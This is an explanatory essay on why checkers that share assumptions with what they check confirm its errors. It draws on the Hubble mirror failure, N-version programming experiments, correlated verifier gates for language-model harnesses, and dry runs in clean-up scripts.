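# Independent verification: why a checker that shares assumptions with the system it checks confirms its errors

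## What does a check tell you when it shares an assumption with what it checks?

Independent verification tests a claim, a product or a planned action against something other than the reasoning that produced it. Engineers and auditors rely on it, mostly where a mistake is much harder to repair than to prevent. The *proposer* is the person, program or AI model that puts forward an answer or an action, and the *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects the proposal before it takes effect.

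A checker that approves a wrong proposal commits a *false acceptance*. Many false acceptances have ordinary causes, such as haste or a poor instrument. Others come from a *shared assumption*, which is a belief, input, rule or piece of code that both the proposer and the checker rely on. If the assumption is false, it leads the proposer to make an error and the checker to approve it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, the failure of two or more components for the same reason. The flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror is an unusually well documented case.

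### One device, two jobs

The Space Shuttle Discovery carried Hubble into orbit on April 24, 1990, and within two months its operators knew that they could not focus it properly. The specification called for 70% of a star's light to fall within a circle of 0.1 arcsecond radius. The actual circle had a radius of 0.7. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the work of a six-member board of investigation, traced the blur to the 2.4-metre primary mirror. Its surface was too flat away from the centre, so light from the edge and light from the middle came to a focus at different distances, a defect called spherical aberration. The error in the reflected light averaged 0.4 wave, ten times the tolerance. (A wave here is one wavelength of red laser light, 632.8 nanometres.)

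Opticians shape a telescope mirror by repeatedly reflecting light off its surface to find errors and polishing selected areas. A spherical mirror is easy to measure this way, but Hubble's design called for a hyperboloid, which is slightly flatter than a sphere towards its edge. Light reflected from even a perfect hyperboloid is hard to interpret, so opticians use a null corrector, a small assembly of lenses or mirrors that bends the test light to fit the curve the finished mirror should have. If the mirror has that curve, the light returns as though from a sphere, and the interference pattern consists of straight, evenly spaced stripes. Bent stripes indicate an error in the surface. The opticians polish until the stripes are straight, which fits the mirror to the curve set by the null corrector.

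Perkin-Elmer, the company that made the mirror, built a new kind of null corrector, a reflective one with two small mirrors and one lens. Its advantage was that engineers could calculate the template from the dimensions of the parts and the gaps between them. Those gaps had to be accurate to within 10 micrometres. When the board examined the device in 1990, still in place at the top of the test tower, the lens was about 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, 130 times the allowance. The board measured the gap optically and with a mechanical rod, and the results agreed to about a tenth of a millimetre. An error of that size and direction accounts for the blur.

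It is less certain how the lens came to be in the wrong place, because the board could not find the records. In the board's reconstruction, technicians positioned the lens with a metal rod of known length, bouncing a focused beam off the rod's polished end. A cap with a small hole fitted over that end to keep the beam centred. The top of the cap had a non-reflecting coating, but some of it had broken away beside the hole, and the beam apparently bounced off the bare patch instead of the rod. Laboratory trials in 1990 persuaded the board that this mistake was "quite easy, even probable" with the equipment. The staff had a hint of the error at the time, because the adjusting screws ran out of travel before the lens reached what seemed to be the right position. They put in spacers to make up the difference.

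The misplaced lens in the test device, the reflective corrector, ruined the telescope because the same device was used both to shape the mirror and to check it. According to Rodney, NASA's head of safety and quality, in the companion report *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, readings through the corrector supplied the data for the computer-controlled polishing machine and were also used to decide whether the finished mirror passed. Perkin-Elmer planned no other test of the final shape, and NASA accepted the plan.

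The last test, in February 1982, found a residual error below 0.014 wave, or about 9 nanometres, which was better than the contract required. That number correctly measured how closely the glass fitted the template, but the template was wrong. The proposal being checked was that the glass had the specified curve. The polishing process was the proposer and the final test was the checker, and both depended on the lens being where the drawings put it.

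NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror, which Kodak tested with two null correctors of completely different design. Like the badly misshapen mirror, the backup matched its templates to better than 0.014 wave at acceptance, but the board had every reason to think the backup's shape was correct.

### The instruments that disagreed

Perkin-Elmer had evidence of the fault in its own building. It owned an older type of null corrector, made of two lenses, and had used it for the early grinding. In May 1981 the staff used this refractive corrector again to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. The reflective corrector could not measure the centre because its own mirrors had holes in the middle. The photograph from that session shows clearly bent stripes. Several people analysed it in 1990 and got 0.4 wave of spherical aberration, which closely matched the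 aberration of the telescope in orbit. Nobody did that analysis in 1981. The procedure required only a reading of the inner zone, and the staff believed that the refractive corrector had errors of its own.

A third instrument, the inverse null corrector, imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror. Technicians swung it under the reflective corrector at the start and end of each test session to check the alignment. The stripes should have been straight but were not. The staff blamed the spacing of the lenses inside the inverse corrector.

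The decision to trust the reflective corrector had some basis. Its designers had aimed for an accuracy of 0.01 wave, and for less with the other two correctors, and the inverse corrector did contain a small design error. But the 0.01 figure assumed that the device was assembled correctly, which the bent stripes put in doubt. The other two correctors were also accurate enough to detect the error, which was 0.4 wave. NASA's board found the refractive corrector accurate to 0.02 wave and the inverse corrector to 0.14 wave.

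Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the reflective corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified". The board found that no one had defined either word or documented the certification. Rodney heard testimony of "absolute confidence" in the reflective device but could not find records to support it. The limited records favoured the refractive corrector, which the staff distrusted. Quality inspectors had watched its final assembly, but there is no record that any inspector watched the reflective corrector being assembled.

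Assembling the telescope and checking whether it formed a sharp image could also have caught the error. At full accuracy, this end-to-end test would have cost about as much as the telescope's optical assembly, since it could have required two extra mirrors at least as large as the primary. The people in charge believed that a less accurate test would be meaningless. The board, with hindsight, disagreed and thought a "much less severe" test would have revealed an error this large. In 1981, an internal Perkin-Elmer review had asked for another test by a different method, in case of "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector", and for a simple check of the assembled optics with a flat mirror about 12 inches across. The company ran neither test, and Rodney found no document explaining what became of the request.

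The mistake was to require the second test to be as precise as the first. A precise test was needed to certify the last hundredth of a wave, but a rough instrument would have been enough to show that the template was wrong by forty times that amount, as long as the instrument did not depend on the position of that one lens.

### What the approval is worth

A small calculation shows how much a shared assumption weakens a check. Suppose that a proposer is wrong 10% of the time, so that out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Suppose that the checker accepts all 900 correct proposals and misses 10% of ordinary errors, but accepts every error that comes from the assumption it shares with the proposer, because it never tests that assumption.

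| Errors that come from the shared assumption | Wrong proposals that pass | All proposals that pass | Wrong share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Half | 55 | 955 | 5.8% |
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the middle row, the shared assumption causes 50 errors, and the checker misses all of them, along with 5 of the other 50. In the bottom row, accepted proposals are wrong exactly as often as unchecked ones.

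For other numbers, let $e$ be the proposer's error rate, $s$ the share of errors that come from the shared assumption and $m$ the checker's miss rate on the rest. The checker's overall miss rate is then $q = s + (1-s)m$, and the wrong share of accepted proposals is

$$\frac{eq}{1 - e + eq}.$$

In the middle row, making the checker perfect on every ordinary error, so that $m$ falls from 10% to zero, lowers the wrong share only from 5.8% to 5.3%. Keeping $m$ at 10% and halving the shared part, from a half of all errors to a quarter, lowers it to 3.5%. A class of errors that a checker always or nearly always accepts is its *blind spot*, and catching more of the other errors does very little about it. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot doesn't remove those errors either.

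These figures are illustrative, and they take the extreme case of a checker that never questions the shared assumption. A real checker may occasionally notice that the assumption is false. The size of $s$ in practice has to be measured. The calculation also shows how a dependent check can do harm. Anyone who believes the check is independent will expect 1.1% of approved proposals to be wrong, but the true figure is five times that in the middle row and nine times in the bottom row. People who trust an approval also tend to stop looking for errors. At Perkin-Elmer, people took the excellent score from the reflective corrector as a reason to disbelieve the instruments that were right.

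### Repetition, redundancy and competence

Three other virtues of a checking process are easily mistaken for independence, and repetition is the most common. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks what could count as checking one's use of words in a language that nobody else could understand. In §265 he considers someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to make certain by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture can confirm the memory only if it can itself be tested for correctness. Otherwise, Wittgenstein remarks, it is as if a man bought several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its contents were true. Extra copies would expose a smudged digit in one of them, but not a reporter's mistake, because every copy contains it. An example in §279 is even closer to the Hubble test. A man insists that he knows how tall he is and lays his hand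 on top of his head to prove it, which he could do whatever his height.

Repeated measurements can agree because they share the same error. In July 1990 the board put the inverse corrector back under the reflective one and compared the pattern with a record from June 1982. The two were virtually identical, which meant that nothing in the apparatus had shifted in eight years. So any further readings of the mirror through the reflective corrector would have agreed with one another and still been wrong.

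Redundancy means having a second component that can take over if the first one breaks. If two pumps share a power cable, one can keep running when the other's bearing wears out, but both stop if the cable fails. NASA ordered the Kodak mirror as a spare. It happened to come with independent instruments, and the board thought that either the mirror or its instruments could have served as a cross-check for gross error. NASA never made the comparison, so the spare provided no information about the mirror in use.

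A useful checker needs evidence that can contradict the proposer, and enough skill to notice when it does. Rodney reports that NASA's own engineers assessed a set of interference photographs midway through the polishing, and that the result appeared to confirm Perkin-Elmer's methods. The engineers worked for a different organisation and had their own expertise, but if those photographs were taken through the reflective corrector, like the data used to guide the polishing, they would have concluded that the mirror was good even if they read the photographs perfectly. NASA's resident quality representative at Perkin-Elmer was also outside the optical team. He had more than 23 years' experience in reliability and quality work but no formal training in optics, so he might well have seen nothing odd in the photograph of May 1981 if someone had handed it to him.

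Each check is also independent only of particular assumptions or parts. The refractive corrector did not depend on the misplaced lens, so it could expose that error. But both it and the reflective corrector depended on the prescribed curve of the mirror, so if the designers had miscalculated the curve, both would have shown a badly shaped mirror as correct. An end-to-end test would catch that error too, because the image would be blurred whatever the prescription. A dependent check can still be useful, as the 1982 test was in ruling out rough patches and uneven polishing. But that test showed only that the mirror had the right shape if the corrector did, and this condition had been dropped by the time the mirror was accepted.

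### When the action cannot be undone

The opticians polished too much glass off the outer part of Hubble's mirror, and nobody could put it back. The error had to be corrected elsewhere in the telescope. Fortunately, it was so regular that lenses and mirrors could cancel it. By NASA's later account, astronauts installed the corrective optics in December 1993. The Los Angeles Times article *3 Tests That Found Hubble Flaw Ignored, Probe Finds* put the expected cost of the repair mission at 50 million dollars.

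For actions of this kind, the approval must rest on something that could show the proposer's reasoning to be wrong, not only on the fact that someone checked it. One way to test this is to pick an assumption in the proposal and ask what the checker would observe differently if that assumption were false. If it would observe nothing different, the approval carries no information about that assumption, however careful the checker is and however often it repeats the check.

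Suppose a clean-up program proposes to delete a database because an inventory file lists it as unused. A checker that consults the same file will approve the deletion even if the file is out of date and the database is still in use. A checker that reads the database's own connection log may find that customers were using it this morning. The log is independent of the inventory, but it doesn't prove that the data are dispensable, since a database that serves one report a year will look idle for months. It also doesn't protect the data if the operator assumes that any conflict with the inventory is a fault in the log. Perkin-Elmer had the equivalent of that log in May 1981, but it had no rule that someone must explain the bent stripes before the polished mirror could go forward.

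## How much do extra checks add when they fail on the same cases?

The calculation above treats the share of errors that proposer and checker have in common as known. In practice someone has to measure it, and software engineers made an early attempt in the 1980s. They wanted programs reliable enough to fly an aircraft, and one idea was *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification. The computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voting routine adopts the majority's answer. A bug in one version does no harm as long as most of the others handle that input correctly. Engineers have used forms of this in railway interlocking, reactor protection and Airbus flight controls. In the Airbus design, one computer monitors another that runs different software, and the pair shuts down if they disagree.

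The extra versions add less when they fail on the same inputs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate work would make matching errors unlikely. Some engineers went further and assumed statistical independence, which means that one version's failure on an input does not change the chance that another version fails on it. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million.

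### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1985; journal version 1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same requirements. Each program uses a set of radar points to evaluate 241 yes-or-no conditions that bear on whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the students had tested their own work, each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 typical inputs. Every program got a different 200, so that the test would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then simulated a working lifetime by running every program on a million random inputs, drawn from a usage pattern that people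 at Boeing considered realistic.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input, and the worst was 0.009. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

A vote among three programs goes wrong only when at least two of them fail on the same input, so its failure rate is a convenient measure of how much their failures overlap. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated this rate from the same data for every trio and found an average of 37 failures per million inputs. Three programs of average quality that failed independently would produce about 1.5 failures per million. Voting made a trio 19 times as reliable as a single program, but independence would have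 made it nearly 480 times as reliable.

Programs could fail together without containing the same mistake. Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code, which puzzled Knight and Leveson until they realised that the faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for that particular input. Copying can't explain the overlap, because all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, and some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

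### The objections

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote them at length and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Much of the dispute was over method. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu pointed to an experiment at UCLA in which two-person teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program. Only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a voting routine compares outputs, and different faults in two programs can make the same output wrong. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested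 independence. They added that the UCLA programs had little room to differ, because the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. Their own specification was six pages long and covered only what the program had to do.

Joseph thought 200 acceptance test inputs were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but they had wanted programs with some faults left in them to study. Heavier testing probably would not have removed the overlap anyway. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. Knight and Leveson suggest this is because the people who construct test data probably overlook the same cases as the people who write the code.

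Joseph also objected that the experiment counted a failure whenever a majority of versions went wrong, even if they went wrong in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable output has failed, and that by Joseph's definition a program that always aborts is perfectly reliable. Their reply seems right for a flight controller, but less obviously right for a check that runs before a deletion, where two different wrong answers produce a disagreement that can stop the action. The distinction seems to have made no difference in this experiment. A student at Virginia repeated the vote condition by condition and got identical results, and two wrong programs necessarily agree on a yes-or-no condition.

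The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led group that included Kelly himself. Sixty programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program, and the group published the results as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson report that the development method was close to UCLA's and that the data again ruled out independent failures.

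Bishop (1995) suggests in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the launch problem may have been close to a worst case. Many of its results are true if any one of several conditions is true. A single true condition masks a mistake in another, so the mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false. Since every program gets the same input, mistakes in two programs tend to show at the same time, even if the mistakes are unrelated. In the simplest case, if the correct result is "false" only 1% of the time, joint failures are about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. Bishop thinks masking could account for one or two orders of magnitude of the joint failures in the launch programs. But masking can't explain all joint failures. The NASA program does mostly arithmetic, which leaves little opportunity for masking, and its versions still failed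 together because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem in the same ways.

### Why separate work produces joint failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offered an explanation before the results of the experiment came out. It starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Among everyone who might have written the program, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion whose version fails on input $x$. This proportion is zero or close to it for an easy input, but may be close to one for an input that depends on an ambiguous sentence in the specification.

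Now choose one version at random and run it on an input that arises at random in use. It fails with probability $E[\theta]$, the average of $\theta(x)$ over the inputs. Then choose a second version, independently of the first. On a given input $x$ each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

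$E[\theta]^2$ is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. So even programmers who never communicate will, on average, write programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

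Suppose that a version has a 10% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of inputs ($\theta = 0.1$) and never fails on the rest ($\theta = 0$). A single version then fails on 1% × 0.1 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If two versions failed independently across all inputs, both would fail on one in a million. Instead, both fail on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, which is 100 times as many. This is because any input that makes one version fail must be a hard one, and a second version has a 10% chance of failing on it instead of its usual 0.1%.

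If the second version serves as a checker, it misses one error in ten, even though its own failure rate is only one in a thousand. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence, because versions that rarely fail can still have nearly all their failures on the same few inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on $\theta$, so they tried several invented distributions. In one of them, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and at most a tenth of the programmers' versions fail on any one input. A majority vote among five versions then reduces the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

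Voting can also make failures more likely. If more than half of all programmers would write a version that fails on a given input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of the invented cases, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added. In another, which Eckhardt and Lee call highly unlikely, a single version fails less often than any vote.

The result holds on average over many possible programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and so fail together less often than independent programs would. The formula gives no way to pick such a pair in advance.

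### Different methods, different hard cases

In Eckhardt and Lee's model every version comes from the same pool of programmers, for whom the same inputs are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods. Call the two difficulty functions $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The probability that a version from each method fails on the same input is

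$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance replaces the variance, and it is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how much the rate of joint failure depends on the overlap in hard inputs. Suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, fails on those with probability 0.1, and never fails on the rest. If both methods have the same hard inputs, they fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If they share half of their hard inputs, they fail together 50 times as often. The rate falls to the independent rate when they share one hundredth of their hard inputs, and to zero when they share none.

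Littlewood and Miller present better-than-independent behaviour as a theoretical possibility. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper that builds on theirs, the covariance is probably not negative in practice, and Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. But Bishop describes real negative correlation in a set of reactor-protection programs. Two of the faults affected similar functions, but one could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they never caused failures together, though nobody had planned this. The same programs also contained pairs of faults that caused failures together thousands of times as often as they would if they were independent, mostly because of problems in the requirements.

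So using a different programming language or a different team may add little if neither changes which cases are hard. Hubble's two null correctors could fail separately, because a misplaced lens in one could not affect the other's measurements.

### A chain of gates

A system that checks an action before running it usually requires every checker to approve, not just a majority. Each of these required checkers is a *gate*. In 2026, Hidayet Aksu showed that independent gates each multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by the same factor, so the odds of an error fall exponentially as gates are added. Aksu left open the case of gates that tend to miss the same errors. That July, Han (2026) calculated how much a chain of such gates helps, in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. (A harness is the program around a language model that calls it repeatedly, in this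 case to produce an answer and then to check it.)

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a gate accepts a particular wrong answer. Glaring errors have an $\alpha$ near zero, and errors that look right to this kind of checker have an $\alpha$ near one. Han assumes that, for any one answer, each gate decides by a separate draw with the same probability. A wrong answer then gets past $k$ gates with probability $\alpha^k$, and the average over all wrong answers is $m_k = E[\alpha^k]$. With two gates this is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again, with $\alpha$ in place of $\theta$. If a share $p_0$ of the answers is right to begin with, and the gates never reject a right answer, the wrong share of the answers that pass all $k$ gates is

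$$\frac{(1-p_0)\,m_k}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}.$$

Han's correlation parameter is the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of $\alpha$. It is 0 if every wrong answer is equally likely to slip through, which is the independent case. It is 1 if every wrong answer either always passes or never does. A second gate then adds nothing.

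In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong at the start, a gate accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and $\rho$ is 0.3. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the first gate stops 700 and accepts 300. The second gate accepts 51% of those 300, which leaves 153, whereas an independent gate would accept 30% and leave 90. The third gate accepts 62% of the wrong answers that reach it, and the fifth accepts 74%. The rate rises because many of the errors that get through the earlier gates are the kind that this checker tends to accept. In the end, 49 of the 1,000 pass all five gates, compared with two or three if the gates were independent.

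| Gates | Wrong share of accepted answers if the gates are independent | Wrong share with $\rho = 0.3$ | Independence understates failure by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | no difference |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 20 times |
| 10 | 0.00059% | 1.8% | about 3,000 times |

The first row is the most misleading. Someone who tests a single gate will measure its quality correctly and go wrong only when they multiply that result to predict how several gates will perform. With five gates, they would expect about one in 400 accepted answers to be wrong, but the actual figure is one in 21.

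In this example the wrong share keeps falling slowly as the chain gets longer. It stops falling if the checker has a blind spot, meaning that a share $c$ of the wrong answers has an $\alpha$ of exactly 1, because $m_k$ can then never drop below $c$. If half of the answers are wrong at the start and the blind spot covers 10% of the errors, at least 9.1% of accepted answers will be wrong however many gates they have passed.

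Extra gates can even make the accepted answers less accurate, because real checkers also reject some right answers. Han works through a case in which a gate accepts, on average, 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 50% to 79% with five gates, then falls to 62% with twenty. By then, the remaining wrong answers are mostly ones that nearly always pass, and few right answers pass as reliably.

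Han's paper is theoretical, and its only tests use synthetic data. Han generated verdicts for 4,000 simulated wrong answers with a known correlation and showed that the method recovers it. From eight simulated verdicts per answer, the method also predicted the share of right answers after five gates as 95.4%, when the true figure was 95.3%. These tests confirm that the statistics work if real checkers behave like the model, but they aren't evidence that real checkers do. The 4.7% follows from the chosen values of $\bar\alpha$ and $\rho$ and from Han's assumed shape for the spread of $\alpha$. The model also treats all the gates as interchangeable, so it fits repeated calls to one checker better than a mixture of different checkers. The selection effect doesn't depend on those choices, because whenever some errors are easier to miss than others, the errors that survive one gate will be harder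 for the next gate of the same kind to catch.

Once the correlation is high, Han advises spending money on a checker that differs from the proposer instead of on more gates. The checker can use a different model family, a different kind of evidence or an external tool. Littlewood and Miller's covariance term leads to the same advice.

### How to measure the correlation

Two verdicts on each error are enough for an estimate of $\rho$. Collect a set of the proposer's wrong answers, which requires some outside way of knowing that they are wrong, such as a calculation with a known result. Run the checker on each of them twice. Let $m_1$ be the share of all verdicts that are acceptances, and $m_2$ the share of errors that the checker accepted both times. Then

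$$\hat\rho = \frac{m_2 - m_1^2}{m_1(1-m_1)}.$$

Suppose a checker accepts 30% of errors on each run, and accepts 153 out of 1,000 errors on both runs. If the runs were independent, the expected number accepted on both would be 90. The estimated correlation between the runs is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.3, as in Han's example.

This works for a checker whose verdicts vary between runs, as a language model's usually do. A deterministic validator returns the same verdict every time, so $\rho$ is 1 and a repeat run adds nothing.

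Finding a blind spot takes much more effort than finding that gates are correlated, because an error that always passes is hard to tell from one that passes 97% of the time. Han compares two simulated checkers, one that always passes a tenth of the errors and one that passes a tenth of them 97% of the time. A chain of checks by the first can never exceed 91% reliability, while a chain by the second approaches 100%. Their records are nearly indistinguishable at five verdicts per error but clearly different at fifty. The limit of a long chain therefore remains uncertain unless a team runs many repeats.

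The test must use the proposer's own errors. Planted errors are convenient because their locations are known, but a checker may catch every planted typing mistake and still accept the subtle misreading that the proposer tends to make. The test should measure the checker's miss rate on the errors that will reach it, and a checker that resembles the proposer is likely to do worst on those. (Researchers have since found substantial overlap of this kind between language models.) Errors borrowed from another proposer have the same defect as planted ones and will usually make the checker look better than it is.

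### Several versions or one good one

A project could spend the money for extra versions on improving a single version instead. Hatton argued for several versions in *IEEE Software* in 1997. According to Littlewood and colleagues, he claimed that three versions of ordinary quality, combined by a vote, will outperform one state-of-the-art version despite the dependence between the three, and that the advantage grows as the reliability target rises.

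Littlewood and colleagues looked for that growth in existing data by removing the worst of the 27 launch programs one by one, to imitate a better development process. The advantage of a vote of three over a single program fell from 19 times to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 59 after ten and 92 after fifteen. Overall, this supports Hatton. The data from NASA's twenty programs show the opposite trend. The NASA group had tested the programs in six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting made the system 64 times as reliable in a condition where a single program failed on about 6 inputs in 1,000, but only roughly doubled the reliability where a single program failed on 4 in 100,000.

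Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, as Littlewood and colleagues concede. The high ratios from the launch programs also rest on very few failures, since after fifteen removals the average trio failed on fewer than one input in a million. Even so, the opposite trends undermine the claim that several versions are always the better choice. In preliminary modelling, Littlewood and colleagues found that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, and they saw no good way to predict which.

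Bishop treats the choice as a bet. The calculation assumes that each version has the same chance of being fault-free and, pessimistically, that any two faulty versions fail together. A vote of three is then safe if at least two versions are fault-free. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, the vote is no safer than a single version. At 90%, the vote has about a third of a single version's risk, and at 99% about a thirtieth. Diversity therefore helps most when the individual programs are already good, and it can't replace careful work on each of them. The calculation also assumes that faults arise independently in different versions, but one ambiguous requirement can put a fault in all of them. A single version might also have a better than 90% chance of being fault-free if it received the whole budget.

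Bishop's reasoning favours two versions over three when it is safe to stop. A pair that halts whenever its members disagree is unsafe only if both contain faults. If each version independently has a 90% chance of being fault-free, the probability of that is 1%, compared with 2.8% for the vote of three. A proposer and a checker form a pair of this kind. Such a pair halts more often, which is tolerable for a clean-up program but often not for an aircraft in flight.

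### Failure rates too low to test

All these measurements depend on counting joint failures, and some systems will have none to count. Aviation rules in the United States require failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than one in a billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows that testing for failures this rare would take far too long. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

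Independence seems to offer a way round this. Suppose ordinary testing shows that each of three versions fails about once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a million million executions. At one execution per second, the voted system then fails about once in 100 million hours. Multiplying the individual failure rates gives this estimate without the very long test needed to measure it directly. But without independence, the same three versions could have a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred hours, so assuming independence could understate the rate by a factor of up to a million.

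Testing can't confirm the assumption at this level either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, versions would fail together around once in ten billion hours. If the real rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would most likely produce no coincident failures, and the testers might well conclude that the versions were independent. They would then overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

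Knight and Leveson could refute independence because their programs failed together often enough to observe. An experiment on such programs might also confirm independence, but applying the result to far more reliable systems would require extrapolation. Engineers also assume that hardware components fail independently, and Butler and Finelli find that reasonable. Components with separate power supplies and separate, shielded cases wear out for separate physical reasons. Physical separation doesn't prevent shared design errors, because these come from human reasoning and two people can make the same mistake.

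Most checks on consequential actions have far less demanding targets than these. If a checker misses one wrong proposal in ten, testing it on a few hundred of the proposer's own errors will reveal that. A claim of one failure in a billion hours needs evidence other than observed failures, such as a mathematical proof or the argument that a very simple checker may contain no faults.

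## What does a dry run test, and what does it leave untested?

Before running a program that deletes or changes many things at once, engineers often do a *dry run*, a rehearsal that reports what the program would do without doing it. It can look like a second opinion, but it is mostly the same program running twice. A typical clean-up script selects its targets, reports them and then acts on them:

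```
function select_targets():
    return every account whose last recorded login
           is more than 365 days old

function clean_up(dry_run):
    targets = select_targets()
    print the number of targets, then the targets
    if dry_run: stop
    for each account in targets:
        delete(account)
```

The dry run and the real run both call `select_targets` because, if the dry run had its own selection code, the operator might approve one list of accounts and the script might delete another. But sharing the routine also means that any mistake in it, or in the data it reads, affects both runs. The dry run reports the wrong accounts, and the real run then deletes them. In the terms of the last section, the two runs' choices of accounts have a correlation of 1.

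### A table that stopped updating

Suppose a company wants to delete unused accounts, and its script selects those with no login in the past year. The script reads a login table filled by a nightly job, but the job broke seven months ago and nobody noticed. Since the table has no logins from the last seven months, the script selects every account with no login in the five months before the job broke. That includes the account of a customer who took a break during those five months and has logged in every day since.

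The operator does a dry run, which lists 4,200 accounts. She expected roughly that many, because the monthly usage report showed about 4,000 dormant accounts. But the report uses the same login table as the dry run. She then queries the billing system, which keeps its own records, and finds that 1,900 of the 4,200 accounts paid last month.

Some of those 1,900 customers may really have been away for a year while their subscriptions renewed automatically. Deleting their accounts would still be a mistake, because the goal was to remove accounts that nobody wants, and a missing login is only a rough sign of that. The billing query therefore tests the rule as well as the table. It doesn't show that the other 2,300 accounts are safe to delete, because the billing records leave out people with free accounts and employees whose company pays one bill for everyone.

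### What a rehearsal does catch

A dry run is still worth doing. A misspelled column name will stop the script before it deletes anything. If someone types 36 days instead of 365, the list may run to 60,000 accounts, and the operator will probably notice. She may also recognise a name on the list, such as a customer she spoke to last week.

In that last case the useful information comes from the reader. AWS's *dryRun* describes a deletion option in Amazon's cloud service that relies on the user in the same way. The option shows a summary of what would be deleted, and the user confirms that it covers the intended data, then runs the same command without the option. A user who knows only what the summary shows about the data has nothing to compare the summary with.

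Whether a dry run tests permissions depends on where it stops. The script above never calls `delete` during the dry run, so the dry run could pass and the real run could then fail because the script isn't allowed to delete anything. That failure is harmless, but it shows that "the dry run passed" means little unless we know which steps ran.

### What different dry runs cover

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of machines, has two very different dry-run modes. Operators use a command-line program, kubectl, to send requests to the cluster's API server. In client mode, the dry run only prints the object that kubectl would send, according to the manual page *kubectl delete*. Nothing reaches the server, so the server can't reject the object.

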